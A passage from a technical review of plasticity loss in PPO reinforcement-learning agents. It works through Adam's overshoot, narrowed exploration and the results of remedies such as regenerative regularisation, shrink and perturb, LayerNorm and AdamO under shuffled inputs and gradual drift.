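Each step is the learning rate times $m/\sqrt{v}$, so under a steady gradient it is about equal to the learning rate, however large the gradient is. The usual decay rates are $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.999$, so $m$ adjusts to a new gradient within tens of updates, but $v$ takes thousands.

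Suppose an agent has mastered its task, so that its gradients, and with them $m$ and $v$, are close to zero. The observations then change, and a weight gets a constant large gradient $g$. After $n$ updates, $m = (1-0.9^n)g$ and $v = (1-0.999^n)g^2$, so

$$\frac{\text{step}}{\text{learning rate}} = \frac{1-0.9^n}{\sqrt{1-0.999^n}}.$$

The first step is $0.1/\sqrt{0.001} \approx 3.2$ times the learning rate. The steps then grow because $m$ rises faster than $\sqrt{v}$, and they peak at about 6.6 times the learning rate after 12 updates.

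| Updates since the change | Step with decay rates 0.9 and 0.999 | Step with both decay rates at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.16 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 5.80 | 0.22 |
| 12 | 6.57 | 0.34 |
| 100 | 3.24 | 0.80 |
| 320 | 1.91 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 1.26 | 1.00 |

Steinparz and colleagues' PPO made 320 updates per batch. Over 320 updates, the weight in this example moves about three times as far as it would if each update moved it by one learning rate. Capping the gradient, as many PPO programs do, does not prevent this if the earlier gradients were far below the cap, because $g$ cancels out of the formula.

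The overshoot depends on how much the gradient grows. In *Adam on Local Time*, Ellis, Jackson and colleagues (2024) derived the general formula for a gradient that suddenly becomes $k$ times as large. If the gradient grows tenfold, the step peaks at about 5.2 times the learning rate. But when they measured PPO's gradients on Craftax, a survival game, the gradients grew by only about 29 percent at the start of each new batch, which the formula translates to a peak of about 1.27 times the learning rate. The game did not change during training, so the measurement doesn't show how much the gradients would grow after an observation change.

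Adam's averages start at zero, so it normally corrects them by dividing $m$ by $1-\beta_1^t$ and $v$ by $1-\beta_2^t$, where $t$ counts updates since training began. Late in training, these divisors are practically 1. Ellis and colleagues' method, *Adam-Rel*, resets $t$ to zero at each new batch but keeps the averages. In the example above, this makes every step exactly one learning rate in size. With PPO, Adam-Rel beat ordinary Adam in 33 of 55 Atari games. Resetting the averages as well as $t$ at every batch did considerably worse than ordinary Adam.

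Making the two decay rates equal also prevents the overshoot, but the results are mixed. Setting both to 0.99 made PPO's failure in Slippery Ant less severe but did not prevent it. Ellis and colleagues found no gain from equal rates on Atari or Craftax. Moalla and colleagues tried equal rates and a full reset at every batch, and neither prevented collapse.

The overshoot is also short compared with the failure it would have to explain. It has nearly gone after 1,000 updates, while the agent in the colour-swap experiment made about 78,000 updates before the old colours returned. The optimiser could still be responsible if its first large steps did lasting damage, for instance by leaving units inactive or making the policy almost certain of one action.

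### Exploration that has narrowed

An agent learns only from the actions it tries. When actions are continuous, such as the torque on a robot's joint, PPO commonly draws them from a normal distribution. The network outputs the mean $\mu$, and a separate learned number, the standard deviation $\sigma$, sets how far the actions spread around it. If $\sigma$ becomes very small, the agent repeats nearly the same action each time it faces the same situation.

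Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a shrinking $\sigma$ is a main cause of plasticity loss in such agents. Their work, a preprint still under review, starts from the derivative

$$\frac{\partial \log \pi(a \mid s)}{\partial \mu} = \frac{a-\mu}{\sigma^2}.$$

A typical action lies about $\sigma$ from the mean, so the derivative is typically about $1/\sigma$. If $\sigma$ falls from 1 to 0.1, the gradient becomes ten times as large. The curvature of the objective (how quickly the gradient changes) grows with $1/\sigma^2$, so it becomes a hundred times as large. A learning rate that was safe before can then make updates overshoot. Grieco and colleagues prove lower bounds of this kind for PPO's clipped objective, provided certain averages remain finite.

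Clipping adds a second difficulty. For an action one standard deviation above the mean with a positive advantage, the probability ratio reaches 1.2 once updates have moved the mean about $0.2\sigma$ towards the action, and the sample then stops contributing to the gradient. If every batch moved the mean that far, shifting a torque by 1 would take about 5 batches at $\sigma = 1$ and about 50 at $\sigma = 0.1$. Clipping does not strictly limit how far the mean can move, but it discourages large moves in one batch much more when the policy is narrow.

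Grieco and colleagues tested the theory in 30 runs on a simulated robot arm, resetting $\sigma$ to its starting value every 500 iterations. Between resets, the gradient grew slightly faster than $1/\sigma$ and the curvature roughly as $1/\sigma^2$, as predicted. They also repeated Slippery Ant with 100 seeds while recording $\sigma$. In standard PPO, $\sigma$ collapsed along with the reward, whereas L2 regularisation, with or without continual backpropagation, kept $\sigma$ higher.

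Two further runs tested whether $\sigma$ was a cause. In the first, standard PPO used the $\sigma$ recorded from the agent with L2 regularisation and equal decay rates. It earned about as much reward as that agent, roughly 4,000 per episode, without either remedy. In the second, $\sigma$ shrank as in standard PPO, but the learning rate shrank with $\sigma^2$. The reward no longer collapsed, but it stayed slightly above 2,000, so smaller steps stabilised the agent without restoring its ability to adapt.

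Random actions also complicate the earlier comparison of remedies, because Dohare and colleagues scored agents that were still exploring. When Grieco and colleagues ran the final policies without randomness, continual backpropagation with L2 regularisation scored about 20 percent lower than L2 regularisation alone.

In another experiment, Grieco and colleagues locked the first joint of the trained arm, so that it had to reach its targets in a new way. An agent that kept its network weights but had its $\sigma$ reset to 1 solved the new task within 100 iterations, much sooner than agents with an entropy bonus of up to 0.01 or no bonus. On a real arm, it averaged 0.045 over 50 targets, against about −0.01 for the others. This test used only one trained policy per method, so its very small p-values reflect variation between targets, not between training runs.

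### Weights or exploration

The proposed causes are hard to separate because they can reinforce one another. A small $\sigma$ enlarges the gradients, a sudden rise in gradients makes Adam overshoot, and large steps can kill units and lower the rank. Each remedy also affects more than the cause it targets.

| Intervention | Intended target | What else it changed |
|---|---|---|
| L2 regularisation | Growing weights | Kept $\sigma$ higher in Slippery Ant, but increased dead units on shuffled digits |
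| Continual backpropagation | Little-used units | Kept weights small and raised the rank |
| Equal Adam decay rates | Oversized steps | Raised the rank on Atari |
| PFO | Shifting features | Reduced dead units and violations of the clip limits |
| Imposed $\sigma$ | Exploration | By the theory, also the size of gradients and the curvature |

The best evidence that the weights matter comes from the shuffled digits. The network became worse at learning new shuffles even though exploration played no part, since a classifier doesn't choose its data. The collapse that Moalla and colleagues observed is also hard to blame on narrow exploration, because the failed policies chose actions almost at random. Grieco and colleagues write that $\sigma$ alone can fully explain the effectiveness of the techniques they examined. That may be true in Slippery Ant, but $\sigma$ alone can't explain plasticity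 loss in general.

The locked-joint experiment is the most direct evidence for the exploration explanation. The network kept all its trained weights, and resetting a single number let it learn quickly, so those weights can't have been the main obstacle. The run with an imposed $\sigma$ supports the same conclusion. But both experiments changed the effects of actions, not the observations, and both used normally distributed actions.

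The mathematics does not apply to agents that choose from a short list of actions, like those in Jelly Bean World. A narrow normal policy produces large gradients, but an agent that is almost certain of one listed action gets very small gradients from taking it. Either way, the agent rarely tries alternatives.

Narrowed exploration is a more likely explanation for the failed colour swap than plasticity loss. An entropy bonus and Reactive Exploration both improved recovery without resetting the weights. PPO also failed at the first swap, whereas Dohare and colleagues found that plasticity loss usually builds up over many tasks and may not appear after only a few. Narrowed exploration can't be the whole explanation, though, because the same kind of agent recovered from a rotation even without an entropy bonus.

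A direct test would be to change a trained robot's observations and then train it with either old or fresh weights, and with $\sigma$ either small or reset. If old weights learned as fast as fresh ones when $\sigma$ was reset in both, narrowed exploration would explain the delay. If old weights were still slower, at least part of the cause would be the weights or the optimiser's averages, and resetting only the averages would show which.

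## Shuffled inputs and the remedies tested on them

The agents in the colour-swap experiment went through only three changes, too few for the kind of plasticity loss that builds up slowly over many tasks. Juliani and Ash (2024), in *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO through nine changes in a row. In one condition, each change shuffled the input anew, so the observations changed while the task stayed the same. They compared an agent that kept its weights with one that started afresh after each shuffle, and tested nine remedies.

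### The shuffle experiment

The main test environment was a small maze where blue jewels earn +1 and red jewels earn −1. An episode lasts 100 steps. The agent receives an 11-by-11 grid in which four numbers encode the contents of each cell, or 484 numbers in all. A shuffle moves whole cells. For example, the contents of the top-left cell might arrive in position 73 throughout one round and in position 12 throughout the next.

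The network has two hidden layers, and every input connects to every unit in the first one, so the network does not rely on which cells are neighbours. A shuffled maze is therefore no harder to learn from scratch than the original.

Juliani and Ash also used CoinRun, a platform game with computer-generated levels. Its observations are colour images of 64 by 64 pixels, and the shuffle rearranges 64 blocks of 8 by 8 pixels. This scatters anything larger than a block, but the network is convolutional with filters 4 pixels wide, so many filter positions still cover an intact piece of the picture within a single block.

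Training ran for ten rounds, with 100 levels per round and five random seeds per agent. The shuffle stayed fixed within a round and changed between rounds. Each round lasted 20,000 iterations of acting and updating in the maze and 5,000 in CoinRun, which was long enough for learning to converge in the first round. Policies did not collapse in longer preliminary runs without any change, so training length alone probably doesn't explain a later decline.

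Each agent's score is its average reward at the end of a round minus its average at the end of the first round. An agent that averaged 6 at the end of the first round and 4.5 at the end of the tenth would score −1.5. An ideal learner would score zero after every shuffle. This measure shows whether an agent got worse at learning, but not which agent earned the most reward or how quickly each one recovered.

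The warm-started agent got worse over the rounds compared with the reset agent. In the maze, the difference was significant on both training levels ($p = 0.04$) and unseen levels ($p = 0.02$). With five runs per agent, this is modest evidence, but Juliani and Ash found the same gap in CoinRun.

Two further conditions leave the meaning of the input unchanged. In the *window* condition, each round replaces the old levels with 100 new ones. In the *expand* condition, each round adds 100 new levels to the old ones, so the last round has 1,000. A good learner should do at least as well in later window rounds as in the first. In the expand condition, its training reward should fall because there is more to master, and its reward on unseen levels should rise.

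Juliani and Ash also describe a clear decline in the window condition, which is surprising because the new levels come from the same distribution as the old ones. In the maze, however, the gap between the warm-started and reset agents in this condition was not significant ($p = 0.47$). When levels accumulated, the warm-started agent did slightly better than the reset agent on training levels and slightly worse on unseen ones, but neither difference was significant. The maze results therefore give statistical support for plasticity loss under only one of the three changes, shuffling.

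### Weight size and dead units

Juliani and Ash looked for what accompanies the decline by measuring the agents' networks at the end of training in 27 combinations of remedy and condition. Agents with larger weights or more dead units had lost more reward. Neither the size of the gradients nor the size of the weight changes between updates had a significant linear relation to reward.

Juliani and Ash also fitted a regression that predicts the change in reward from five measurements at once. On training levels, larger weights still went with lower reward ($p = 0.004$), but the number of dead units did not significantly predict the change ($p = 0.93$). On unseen levels, the number of dead units was a significant predictor ($p = 0.003$) and weight size was not ($p = 0.15$). They suggest that plasticity loss may depend on how far the weights have moved from their starting distribution, and that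 dead units may be a consequence of this movement.

The regression can't establish this, as they acknowledge. It has only 27 points for five correlated measurements, and the points come from remedies that differ in much more than weight size. The points also come from all three conditions, so the link is not specific to shuffling. The remedies themselves provide a better test because each acts on a different part of the network.

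### Three remedies that fail under shuffling

*Final-layer reset* replaces the weights in the output layers of the policy and the critic with new random ones each time the transformation changes. When the inputs were shuffled, it did no better than training without a reset.

Resetting the output layer should have helped if narrowed exploration were the main cause of slow relearning, but it did not. A fresh output layer usually makes the action probabilities roughly equal again, so the agent goes back to trying every action. PPO also had an entropy bonus throughout these experiments, unlike the plain PPO that failed the colour swap. The main obstacle under shuffling is therefore more likely to be the old weights in the earlier layers, which received inputs in the wrong places. However, large outputs from those layers could make even a fresh output layer assign one action a much higher probability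 than the others.

*Plasticity injection* adds a new output layer without changing the agent's behaviour at first. The output becomes

$$y = h_{\text{old}}(x) + h_{\text{new}}(x) - h_{\text{copy}}(x),$$

where $x$ is the output of the layer below, and $h_{\text{new}}$ and $h_{\text{copy}}$ start with the same random weights. Only $h_{\text{new}}$ learns from then on. If the old layer outputs 0.7 and the two new ones output 0.2 each, the total is still 0.7. In the maze, this remedy did worse than no remedy at all in all three conditions. Preserving the old behaviour has little value after a shuffle, because that behaviour now responds to the wrong cells, and $h_{\text{new}}$ must learn to cancel it.

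*CReLU* changes the units instead. Each unit passes on two numbers, ReLU of its sum and ReLU of the negated sum. A sum of 0.3 gives (0.3, 0) and a sum of −0.3 gives (0, 0.3), so some gradient gets through whatever the sign, and the unit can't die in the usual way. CReLU solved the problem in the maze when the levels changed, but under shuffling it declined much more than the ordinary network did, so keeping every unit alive is evidently not enough. The comparison is not perfectly clean, because Juliani and Ash gave the affected layers half as many weights to keep the number of outputs the same.

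### Pulling the weights back

The remedies that did help under shuffling all move weights back towards the values, or at least the size, they had before training. The simplest is L2 regularisation, whose penalty is proportional to $\lVert\theta\rVert^2$. *Regenerative regularisation* instead pulls each weight towards its own starting value $\theta_0$ with the penalty

$$\alpha \lVert \theta - \theta_0 \rVert^2.$$

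Regenerative and L2 regularisation affect a dead unit differently. Only the penalty moves the unit's weights, and with Adam its steady gradient changes each weight by about the full learning rate per update. If a weight started at 0.1 and has since drifted to −0.4, regenerative regularisation could bring it back to 0.1 in about 1,000 updates at the learning rate of 0.0005 that Juliani and Ash used in the maze. The unit may then respond again. L2 regularisation would bring the weight to zero in about 800 updates, but the unit would still be useless. This is consistent with the rise in dead units under L2 regularisation on shuffled digits.

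*Shrink and perturb*, which Ash and Adams proposed in 2020, scales all weights down and mixes in fresh random ones:

$$\theta \leftarrow (1-\beta)\,\theta + \beta\,\theta_{\text{fresh}}.$$

Juliani and Ash used $\beta = 0.5$ and applied the update once at every change. Consider a dead unit with two inputs that are each 0 or 1. Its weights are −0.4 and 0.2 and its bias is −0.3, so the largest sum it can reach is −0.1. If the fresh weights are 0.6 and 0.5 and the fresh bias is 0, the update gives

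$$0.5 \times (-0.4) + 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.1, \qquad 0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.35,$$

and a bias of −0.15. The sum is now 0.20 when only the second input is 1 and 0.30 when both are, so the unit is active again and can learn. Other random draws would leave it dead. The same update also brings a weight of 2 down to about 1, which halves the distance it has to travel if the new shuffle calls for a value near zero.

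The *soft* form applies the same formula after every gradient step, with $\beta = 10^{-6}$. Without other updates, a weight would take about 693,000 steps to shrink to half its size. If every step draws new random weights, the draws largely cancel, and the accumulated noise stays below a thousandth of the spread of the initial weights. Soft shrink and perturb is then almost the same as slow, steady weight decay, so its success is weak evidence that adding randomness helps.

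*ReDo* resets individual units. At fixed intervals, it divides each unit's average output on a sample of recent inputs by the average for its layer. Any unit below a threshold, 0.025 in these experiments, gets new weights. If units in a layer average 0.4, a unit that averages 0.005 has a ratio of 0.0125, so ReDo resets it. ReDo reduced the decline under shuffling but was the weakest of the five helpful methods overall, and it did worse than no remedy when levels accumulated. Juliani and Ash suggest that it couldn't benefit from what the agent had learned in earlier rounds.

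### Training levels and unseen levels

*Layer normalisation*, or LayerNorm, rescales the sums inside a layer before the ReLU step. It subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation:

$$\hat z_i = \frac{z_i - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

After LayerNorm, a layer's sums average zero, so unless they are all equal, at least one is positive and its unit is active after the ReLU. Many versions add learned offsets, which can weaken this protection. For example, an ordinary ReLU alone would turn sums of −5, −4 and −3 into zeros, but LayerNorm first changes them to about −1.2, 0 and 1.2, so the third unit is active. Doubling all the layer's incoming weights and biases also leaves the rescaled sums unchanged.

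Under shuffling, LayerNorm restored the agent's ability to learn its training levels, but the agent's performance on unseen levels declined more than it did with no remedy. Combining LayerNorm with either soft shrink and perturb or regenerative regularisation removed both problems. The table compares each agent in the maze with the reset agent after the last shuffle. Juliani and Ash give no significance test for ReDo.

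| Agent | Training levels | Unseen levels |
|---|---|---|
| Warm start, no remedy | Worse ($p = 0.04$) | Worse ($p = 0.02$) |
| Final-layer reset | Worse ($p = 0.04$) | Worse ($p = 0.04$) |
| Plasticity injection | Worse ($p < 0.001$) | Worse ($p = 0.007$) |
| CReLU | Worse ($p < 0.001$) | Worse ($p < 0.001$) |
| L2 regularisation | No significant difference ($p = 0.94$) | Worse ($p = 0.02$) |
| Shrink and perturb | No significant difference ($p = 0.93$) | No significant difference ($p = 0.39$) |
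| Soft shrink and perturb | No significant difference ($p = 0.65$) | No significant difference ($p = 0.06$) |
| Regenerative regularisation | No significant difference ($p = 0.90$) | No significant difference ($p > 0.99$) |
| LayerNorm | No significant difference ($p = 0.45$) | Worse ($p < 0.001$) |
| LayerNorm with soft shrink and perturb | No significant difference ($p = 0.84$) | No significant difference ($p = 0.82$) |
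| LayerNorm with regenerative regularisation | No significant difference ($p = 0.21$) | No significant difference ($p = 0.45$) |

L2 regularisation has the same weakness as LayerNorm, although Juliani and Ash list it among the methods that help with both problems. For both methods, the decline is relative to the agent's own first round. LayerNorm often improves learning even when nothing changes, so an agent that uses it may start with a higher score and have further to fall. The figures do not show that such an agent ended with less reward than the others.

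With five runs per agent, a test can easily miss a moderate gap, so finding no significant difference also doesn't show that the agents perform equally well. Soft shrink and perturb comes close to performing significantly worse on unseen levels.

Under shuffling, the remedies brought a warm-started agent back to about the level of the reset agent, but none significantly beat it. The warm-started agent showed no clear sign of reusing its earlier skill, though it may have learned faster within each round, which the end-of-round scores would not measure. When levels accumulated instead, regenerative regularisation, shrink and perturb, LayerNorm and both combinations all beat the reset agent on training levels, because the input kept its meaning and the old weights were still useful.

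Juliani and Ash chose the strength of L2 regularisation, regenerative regularisation, ReDo and both forms of shrink and perturb by trying several values on the shuffle condition itself, so the shuffle results show these methods at their best. The best strength also varied between environments. For regenerative regularisation it was 0.0001 in the maze and 0.01 in CoinRun, so an engineer could hardly guess the best value before a fault occurs.

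Final-layer reset, plasticity injection, ordinary shrink and perturb, and the reset baseline also had the advantage of acting exactly when the shuffle changed. On a real machine, someone would have to notice the change first. ReDo acts on a fixed schedule, and L2 regularisation, regenerative regularisation, soft shrink and perturb, LayerNorm and CReLU are always active, so none of these methods depends on detecting the change.

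In CoinRun, LayerNorm, regenerative regularisation and soft shrink and perturb were again the most effective methods, while final-layer reset, plasticity injection and CReLU again did not fully solve the problem. The ranking was similar in Jumper and Fruitbot, two more games of the same family. Juliani and Ash recommend LayerNorm with soft shrink and perturb as the best combination across their tests.

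### Reordered channels in changing games

A more recent experiment lasted much longer but changed two things at once. *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* (Rosseau, Müller and Nowé, 2026) trained PPO on MinAtar, a set of miniature Atari games, with eight random seeds. The agent played Breakout, Asterix, Space Invaders and Freeway in random order, for 15 million steps at a time, until it had played each game 20 times, for a total of 1.2 billion steps and 79 switches.

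The observation is a stack of ten 10-by-10 grids, or channels, most of which show where one kind of object is. At every switch, the program also put the channels in a new random order. This changes which channel shows each kind of object, but not where the objects appear in the grid. Ten channels have about 3.6 million possible orders, so the agent will almost certainly never see the same order twice.

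Rosseau and colleagues' remedy controls how much a layer stretches or squeezes its inputs in different directions. The stretch factors are the *singular values* of the layer's weight matrix. Suppose a layer has singular values of 2 and 0.5. When gradient descent updates the layer below, the network's output changes in proportion to the square of these values, so it changes 16 times as fast in one direction as in the other. A learning rate that is safe for the fast direction is then far too small for the slow one. A new task may require change in any direction, so ideally all singular values would stay close to 1. When this holds throughout a network, it is called *dynamical isometry*.

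The method adds a penalty for every weight matrix $W$,

$$R(W) = \lVert W^\top W - I \rVert^2 = \sum_i (\sigma_i^2 - 1)^2,$$

where $\sigma_i$ are the singular values, or uses $WW^\top$ if the layer has more inputs than outputs. Singular values of 2 and 0.5 give a penalty of $9 + 0.5625 \approx 9.56$, and the penalty is zero only if all of them equal 1. Keeping the overall size of the weights constant is a weaker requirement. Squared singular values of 1.9 and 0.1 average exactly 1, so a method that only controls overall size would leave them alone, whereas this penalty is 1.62.

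*AdamO*, their version of Adam, applies the penalty outside the optimiser's running averages:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, \frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v}+\varepsilon} - \eta_{\text{iso}}\, \lambda\, \nabla R.$$

Here $\hat m$ and $\hat v$ are computed only from the task's gradients. If they also included the penalty's gradient, Adam would rescale both together, and the penalty's strength would vary across weights and over time.

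The penalty can also revive dead units, because it acts directly on the weights and pushes those of different units towards right angles. For example, take two inputs that are never negative, an active unit with weights (1, 0) and a dead one with weights (0, −1). If training turns the active unit to (0.8, 0.6), the two are no longer at right angles. The penalty then pushes the dead unit towards a direction such as (0.6, −0.8), where it responds to the first input. Dead units may stay dead, however, if the active units move in ways that keep the two groups at right angles.

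Plain PPO gradually lost its ability to learn the games, while PPO with AdamO performed consistently through all 20 cycles and matched or beat the other remedies tested. This held for both ReLU units, which set negative sums to zero, and MaxMin units, which sort their sums in pairs. Because the same four games kept returning, harder games can't explain plain PPO's decline. The results are shown only as curves, so the exact size of the gain is unclear.

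It is unclear how much of PPO's decline came from the reordered channels, because each new order came with a new game, and a new game alone may cause plasticity loss. Rosseau and colleagues also tested AdamO with PPO on eight other arcade games without any reordering, and AdamO again did better than standard methods. They tested shuffling as the only change in supervised learning, where a classifier went through 1,000 pixel shuffles of CIFAR-10 photographs and their methods outperformed the alternatives. These results support AdamO under several kinds of repeated change, but they don't show how PPO responds to altered observations alone.

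### Remedies tested on other changes

Four further studies tested related remedies with PPO, but none of them altered the observation function. *Parseval regularisation* is a close relative of AdamO's penalty. Chung, Cherif and colleagues (2024), in *Parseval Regularization for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, added

$$\lambda \lVert WW^\top - sI \rVert^2$$

to the loss for every layer except the last, with a constant $s$ that sets the size of the weights. They used PPO and a variant of it on tasks with changing goals, rewards or physics. Their largest test had 20 sequences of ten robot-arm tasks, with three runs per sequence. Parseval regularisation helped more than LayerNorm, shrink and perturb or regenerative regularisation.

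Chung and colleagues avoided shuffled inputs, arguing that such drastic changes may be unrealistic and leave an agent little to reuse. This objection is somewhat convincing for camera images. A reordered data feed is a realistic case of shuffling, although the engineer who reordered the columns could restore their original order.

Their further experiments also cast doubt on weight size as the main cause of plasticity loss. They split the penalty into two parts, one that keeps the units' weights at right angles and one that keeps their size constant. The first part helped considerably more than the second, and the full penalty worked best. They also started some agents with unusually large weights or low-rank weight matrices, and these agents didn't necessarily fail to learn. Large weights may therefore accompany plasticity loss without being enough to cause it.

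*Weight clipping* limits only the size of the weights. *Weight Clipping for Deep Continual and Reinforcement Learning* (Elsayed, Lan and colleagues, 2024) resets any weight that leaves the range from $-\kappa s$ to $\kappa s$ to the nearest limit, where $s$ is the largest size a weight can have at the start. A common choice is $s = 1/\sqrt{n}$ for a layer with $n$ inputs. For a network with 484 inputs, like the one in the maze, $s$ is about 0.045, and with $\kappa = 2$ no first-layer weight can exceed 0.091 in size. At a learning rate of 0.0005, a weight could cross this range in about 364 full-sized updates. Unlike L2 or regenerative regularisation, clipping does not pull on weights inside the range.

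Elsayed and colleagues tested PPO with weight clipping only on simulated robots in unchanging environments, where it prevented policy collapse in results averaged over 30 runs. Their test of shuffled inputs instead used a classifier that learned handwritten digits under 200 different shuffles. Nearly every remedy maintained its accuracy in that test, so it does little to show which remedies work better.

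*Calibrated partial resets* combine features of ReDo and shrink and perturb. McCutcheon, Chatzaroulas and Fallah (2026), in *Calibrated Partial Resets*, score each unit by the size of its gradients relative to the average for its layer, and call this score $u$. At regular intervals, the method replaces a fraction

$$r = \rho \cdot \min\!\left(\frac{2}{1+e^{\kappa(u-1)}},\, 1\right)$$

of the unit's incoming weights with fresh random values, in the same way as shrink and perturb, and shrinks its outgoing weights by the same fraction. With their usual settings of $\rho = 0.015$ and $\kappa = 16$, a unit at or below the average gets a pull of 1.5 percent, while a unit 20 percent above it gets only about 0.1 percent. A unit that stays dead would lose half its old weights after 46 such pulls, without the sudden jump of a full reset.

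McCutcheon and colleagues trained PPO for 400 million steps on a version of Slippery Ant and on a humanoid robot. They changed the friction every 20 million steps and used 15 seeds. The table gives the final returns, averaged over the middle half of the runs.

| Method | Ant | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated partial resets | 7,494 | 4,611 |
| Continual backpropagation | 5,643 | 2,487 |
| ReDo | 3,883 | 2,021 |
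| Shrink and perturb | −341 | 3,477 |
| Adam, no remedy | −1,921 | 1,737 |

Shrink and perturb ended far behind ReDo on the ant but well ahead of it on the humanoid, so neither method is better in general. The results of shrink and perturb on the ant varied greatly, and roughly a quarter of its runs there still ended near 7,500 or above. With calibrated partial resets, no ant run collapsed by the team's definition. McCutcheon and colleagues state that they do not claim this method solves the problem of changing observations.

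The Forager experiments show that LayerNorm is not always enough to maintain even training reward. Tang and colleagues switched the rewards for two colours of mushroom every 250,000 steps and ran each agent 30 times. All their agents used LayerNorm, but PPO still got steadily worse. Regenerative regularisation prevented the decline completely, while L2 regularisation and shrink-and-perturb prevented most of it. None of these methods raised PPO's reward as much as a recurrent memory did. Tang and colleagues didn't try ReDo or CReLU with PPO.

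Regenerative regularisation is the only single remedy here that did well with PPO under both shuffled inputs and switching rewards. The table lists each remedy's results with PPO and whether the test altered the observations.

| Remedy | Change tested with PPO | Observations altered? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final-layer reset | Shuffled input | Yes | No better than keeping all weights |
| Plasticity injection | Shuffled input | Yes | Worse than no remedy |
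| CReLU | Shuffled input | Yes | Failed, though it helped in the maze when levels changed |
| L2 regularisation | Shuffled input | Yes | Restored reward on training levels but not on unseen ones |
| L2 regularisation | Switching rewards | No | Prevented most of the decline |
| Shrink and perturb | Shuffled input | Yes | No significant gap from a fresh start |
| Shrink and perturb | Switching rewards, friction | No | Prevented most of the decline with rewards, mixed results with friction |
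| Soft shrink and perturb | Shuffled input | Yes | No significant gap from a fresh start, but close to one on unseen levels |
| Regenerative regularisation | Shuffled input | Yes | No significant gap from a fresh start |
| Regenerative regularisation | Switching rewards | No | Prevented the decline |
| ReDo | Shuffled input | Yes | Reduced the decline |
| ReDo | Friction | No | Better than no remedy, but behind calibrated partial resets |
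| LayerNorm | Shuffled input | Yes | Restored reward on training levels but not on unseen ones |
| LayerNorm with soft shrink and perturb or regenerative regularisation | Shuffled input | Yes | No significant gap from a fresh start |
| AdamO | New game with reordered channels | Yes, along with the game | Consistent performance over 20 cycles |
| Parseval regularisation | Goals, rewards or physics | No | Best of the remedies compared |
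| Weight clipping | None, only long training | No | Prevented policy collapse |
| Calibrated partial resets | Friction | No | Highest final return on both robots |

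## Gradual drift compared with sudden change

Most of the PPO tests that altered observations did so suddenly, but wear and temperature usually shift a sensor slowly. Whether slow drift is easier to learn through than a sudden change depends on three quantities. The *rate* is how far the transformation moves per step, the *total distance* is how far it moves in all, and the *period* is how long a recurring change takes to return to its starting point. An angle sensor that slips 3 degrees at once and one that slips 3 degrees over a million steps have the same total distance but very different rates.

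### Keeping up with a moving target

A learner tracks a drift if it corrects errors as fast as the drift creates them. In the simplest model, each update removes a fixed fraction $k$ of the current error $e$, while the drift adds $d$:

$$e \leftarrow (1-k)\,e + d.$$

The error $e$ stops growing when the correction $ke$ equals the drift per update $d$, so it settles at $d/k$. If $k$ is 0.01 and the sensor drifts by 0.001 degrees per update, the error settles at 0.1 degrees, however far the sensor drifts in total. If the sensor drifts 30 times as fast, the error settles at 3 degrees.

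After a sudden slip of 3 degrees, the error starts at 3 degrees and halves every 69 updates. The slow drift takes 3,000 updates to cover the same distance, with an error of about 0.1 degrees for most of that time. Summed over all updates, the error is 300 degrees in both cases, because each update in this model removes the same fraction of the remaining error. Slow drift is therefore easier only if large errors do disproportionate harm or are harder to correct.

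Either sudden change or gradual drift could plausibly do more harm. If harm grows with the square of the error, the sudden slip does about 452 units of harm and the slow drift about 29. In Cart Pole, a lean of 0.1 degrees may do no harm, while a lean of 3 degrees can drive the cart off its track. A large change can also stop an agent from earning the rewards it needs to learn from, as may have happened after the colour swap. However, a very small error may have no visible effect on reward, which leaves the agent without a signal to correct it until it grows.

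For a change that comes and goes, the period matters too. If an offset follows a sine wave with amplitude $A$ and period $T$, the same model gives an error with amplitude of about

$$A\,\frac{2\pi/(kT)}{\sqrt{1+(2\pi/(kT))^2}}.$$

With $k = 0.01$, the error is 6 percent of $A$ for a period of 10,000 updates, but 99 percent for a period of 100. In the second case, the learner barely adjusts before the offset reverses, so it settles between the extremes.

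### Turning sudden changes into gradual ones

The most direct test of whether the pace of change matters comes from supervised learning. Standard tests of plasticity loss abruptly replace one task with another. In *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, Liu and Mou (2026) inserted 50 intermediate steps into each transition.

They did this in three ways, each controlled by a number $\alpha$ that rises from 0 to 1. *Input interpolation* averages the old and new versions of each image:

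$$x^{(\alpha)} = (1-\alpha)\,x^{\text{old}} + \alpha\,x^{\text{new}}.$$

If a pixel has brightness 200 under the old shuffle and 40 under the new one, it has brightness 160 at $\alpha = 0.25$. *Output interpolation* instead changes the labels, first fading the old label into equal probabilities for every class, then fading in the new label. With ten classes, the old label has probability 0.55 at $\alpha = 0.25$, and every class has probability 0.1 at $\alpha = 0.5$. *Task sampling* changes the share of examples that come from each task, without altering the examples themselves. At $\alpha = 0.25$, a quarter of them come from the new task.

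The table gives the main results, averaged over five seeds. Text scores measure overlap with the correct output.

| Test | What changes | Sudden change, no remedy | Gradual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels for handwritten digits | Labels | Training accuracy fell from 100% to chance within 50 tasks | Minor loss after 35 tasks, better than any remedy |
| Random pairs of texts | Texts and answers | Training score declined | Task sampling did best |
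| Shuffled pixels of handwritten characters | Inputs only | Test accuracy fell by about 10% over 100 tasks | Highest accuracy at the 100th task |
| Letter cipher | The cipher | Test score fell to 20% after 50 tasks | Task sampling matched the best remedies |

Gradual change helped more when the steps were finer. Liu and Mou compared a sudden change with steps of 0.5, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.02 in $\alpha$ on the random digit labels and the cipher. When the change was sudden, accuracy dropped sharply after 20 tasks on the digit labels and 12 on the cipher. The smallest step preserved accuracy best, and networks that changed tasks in finer steps also had fewer inactive units.

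The shuffled pixels are the closest match to an observation transformation, because only the inputs change. They showed the mildest plasticity loss, and all the remedies tested, including L2 regularisation, shrink and perturb and ReDo, largely prevented it. The speed of the change therefore mattered most where the labels changed. Part of the benefit of gradual change there may come from the intermediate steps rather than the slower speed, since output interpolation makes the network unlearn the old labels before it learns the new ones.

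The amount of training is another possible explanation. The paper gives the number of passes over the data per task (240 for the digits) but does not state whether the intermediate steps split that number or each get the full number. If each step gets the full number, the gradual runs had about 50 times as much training.

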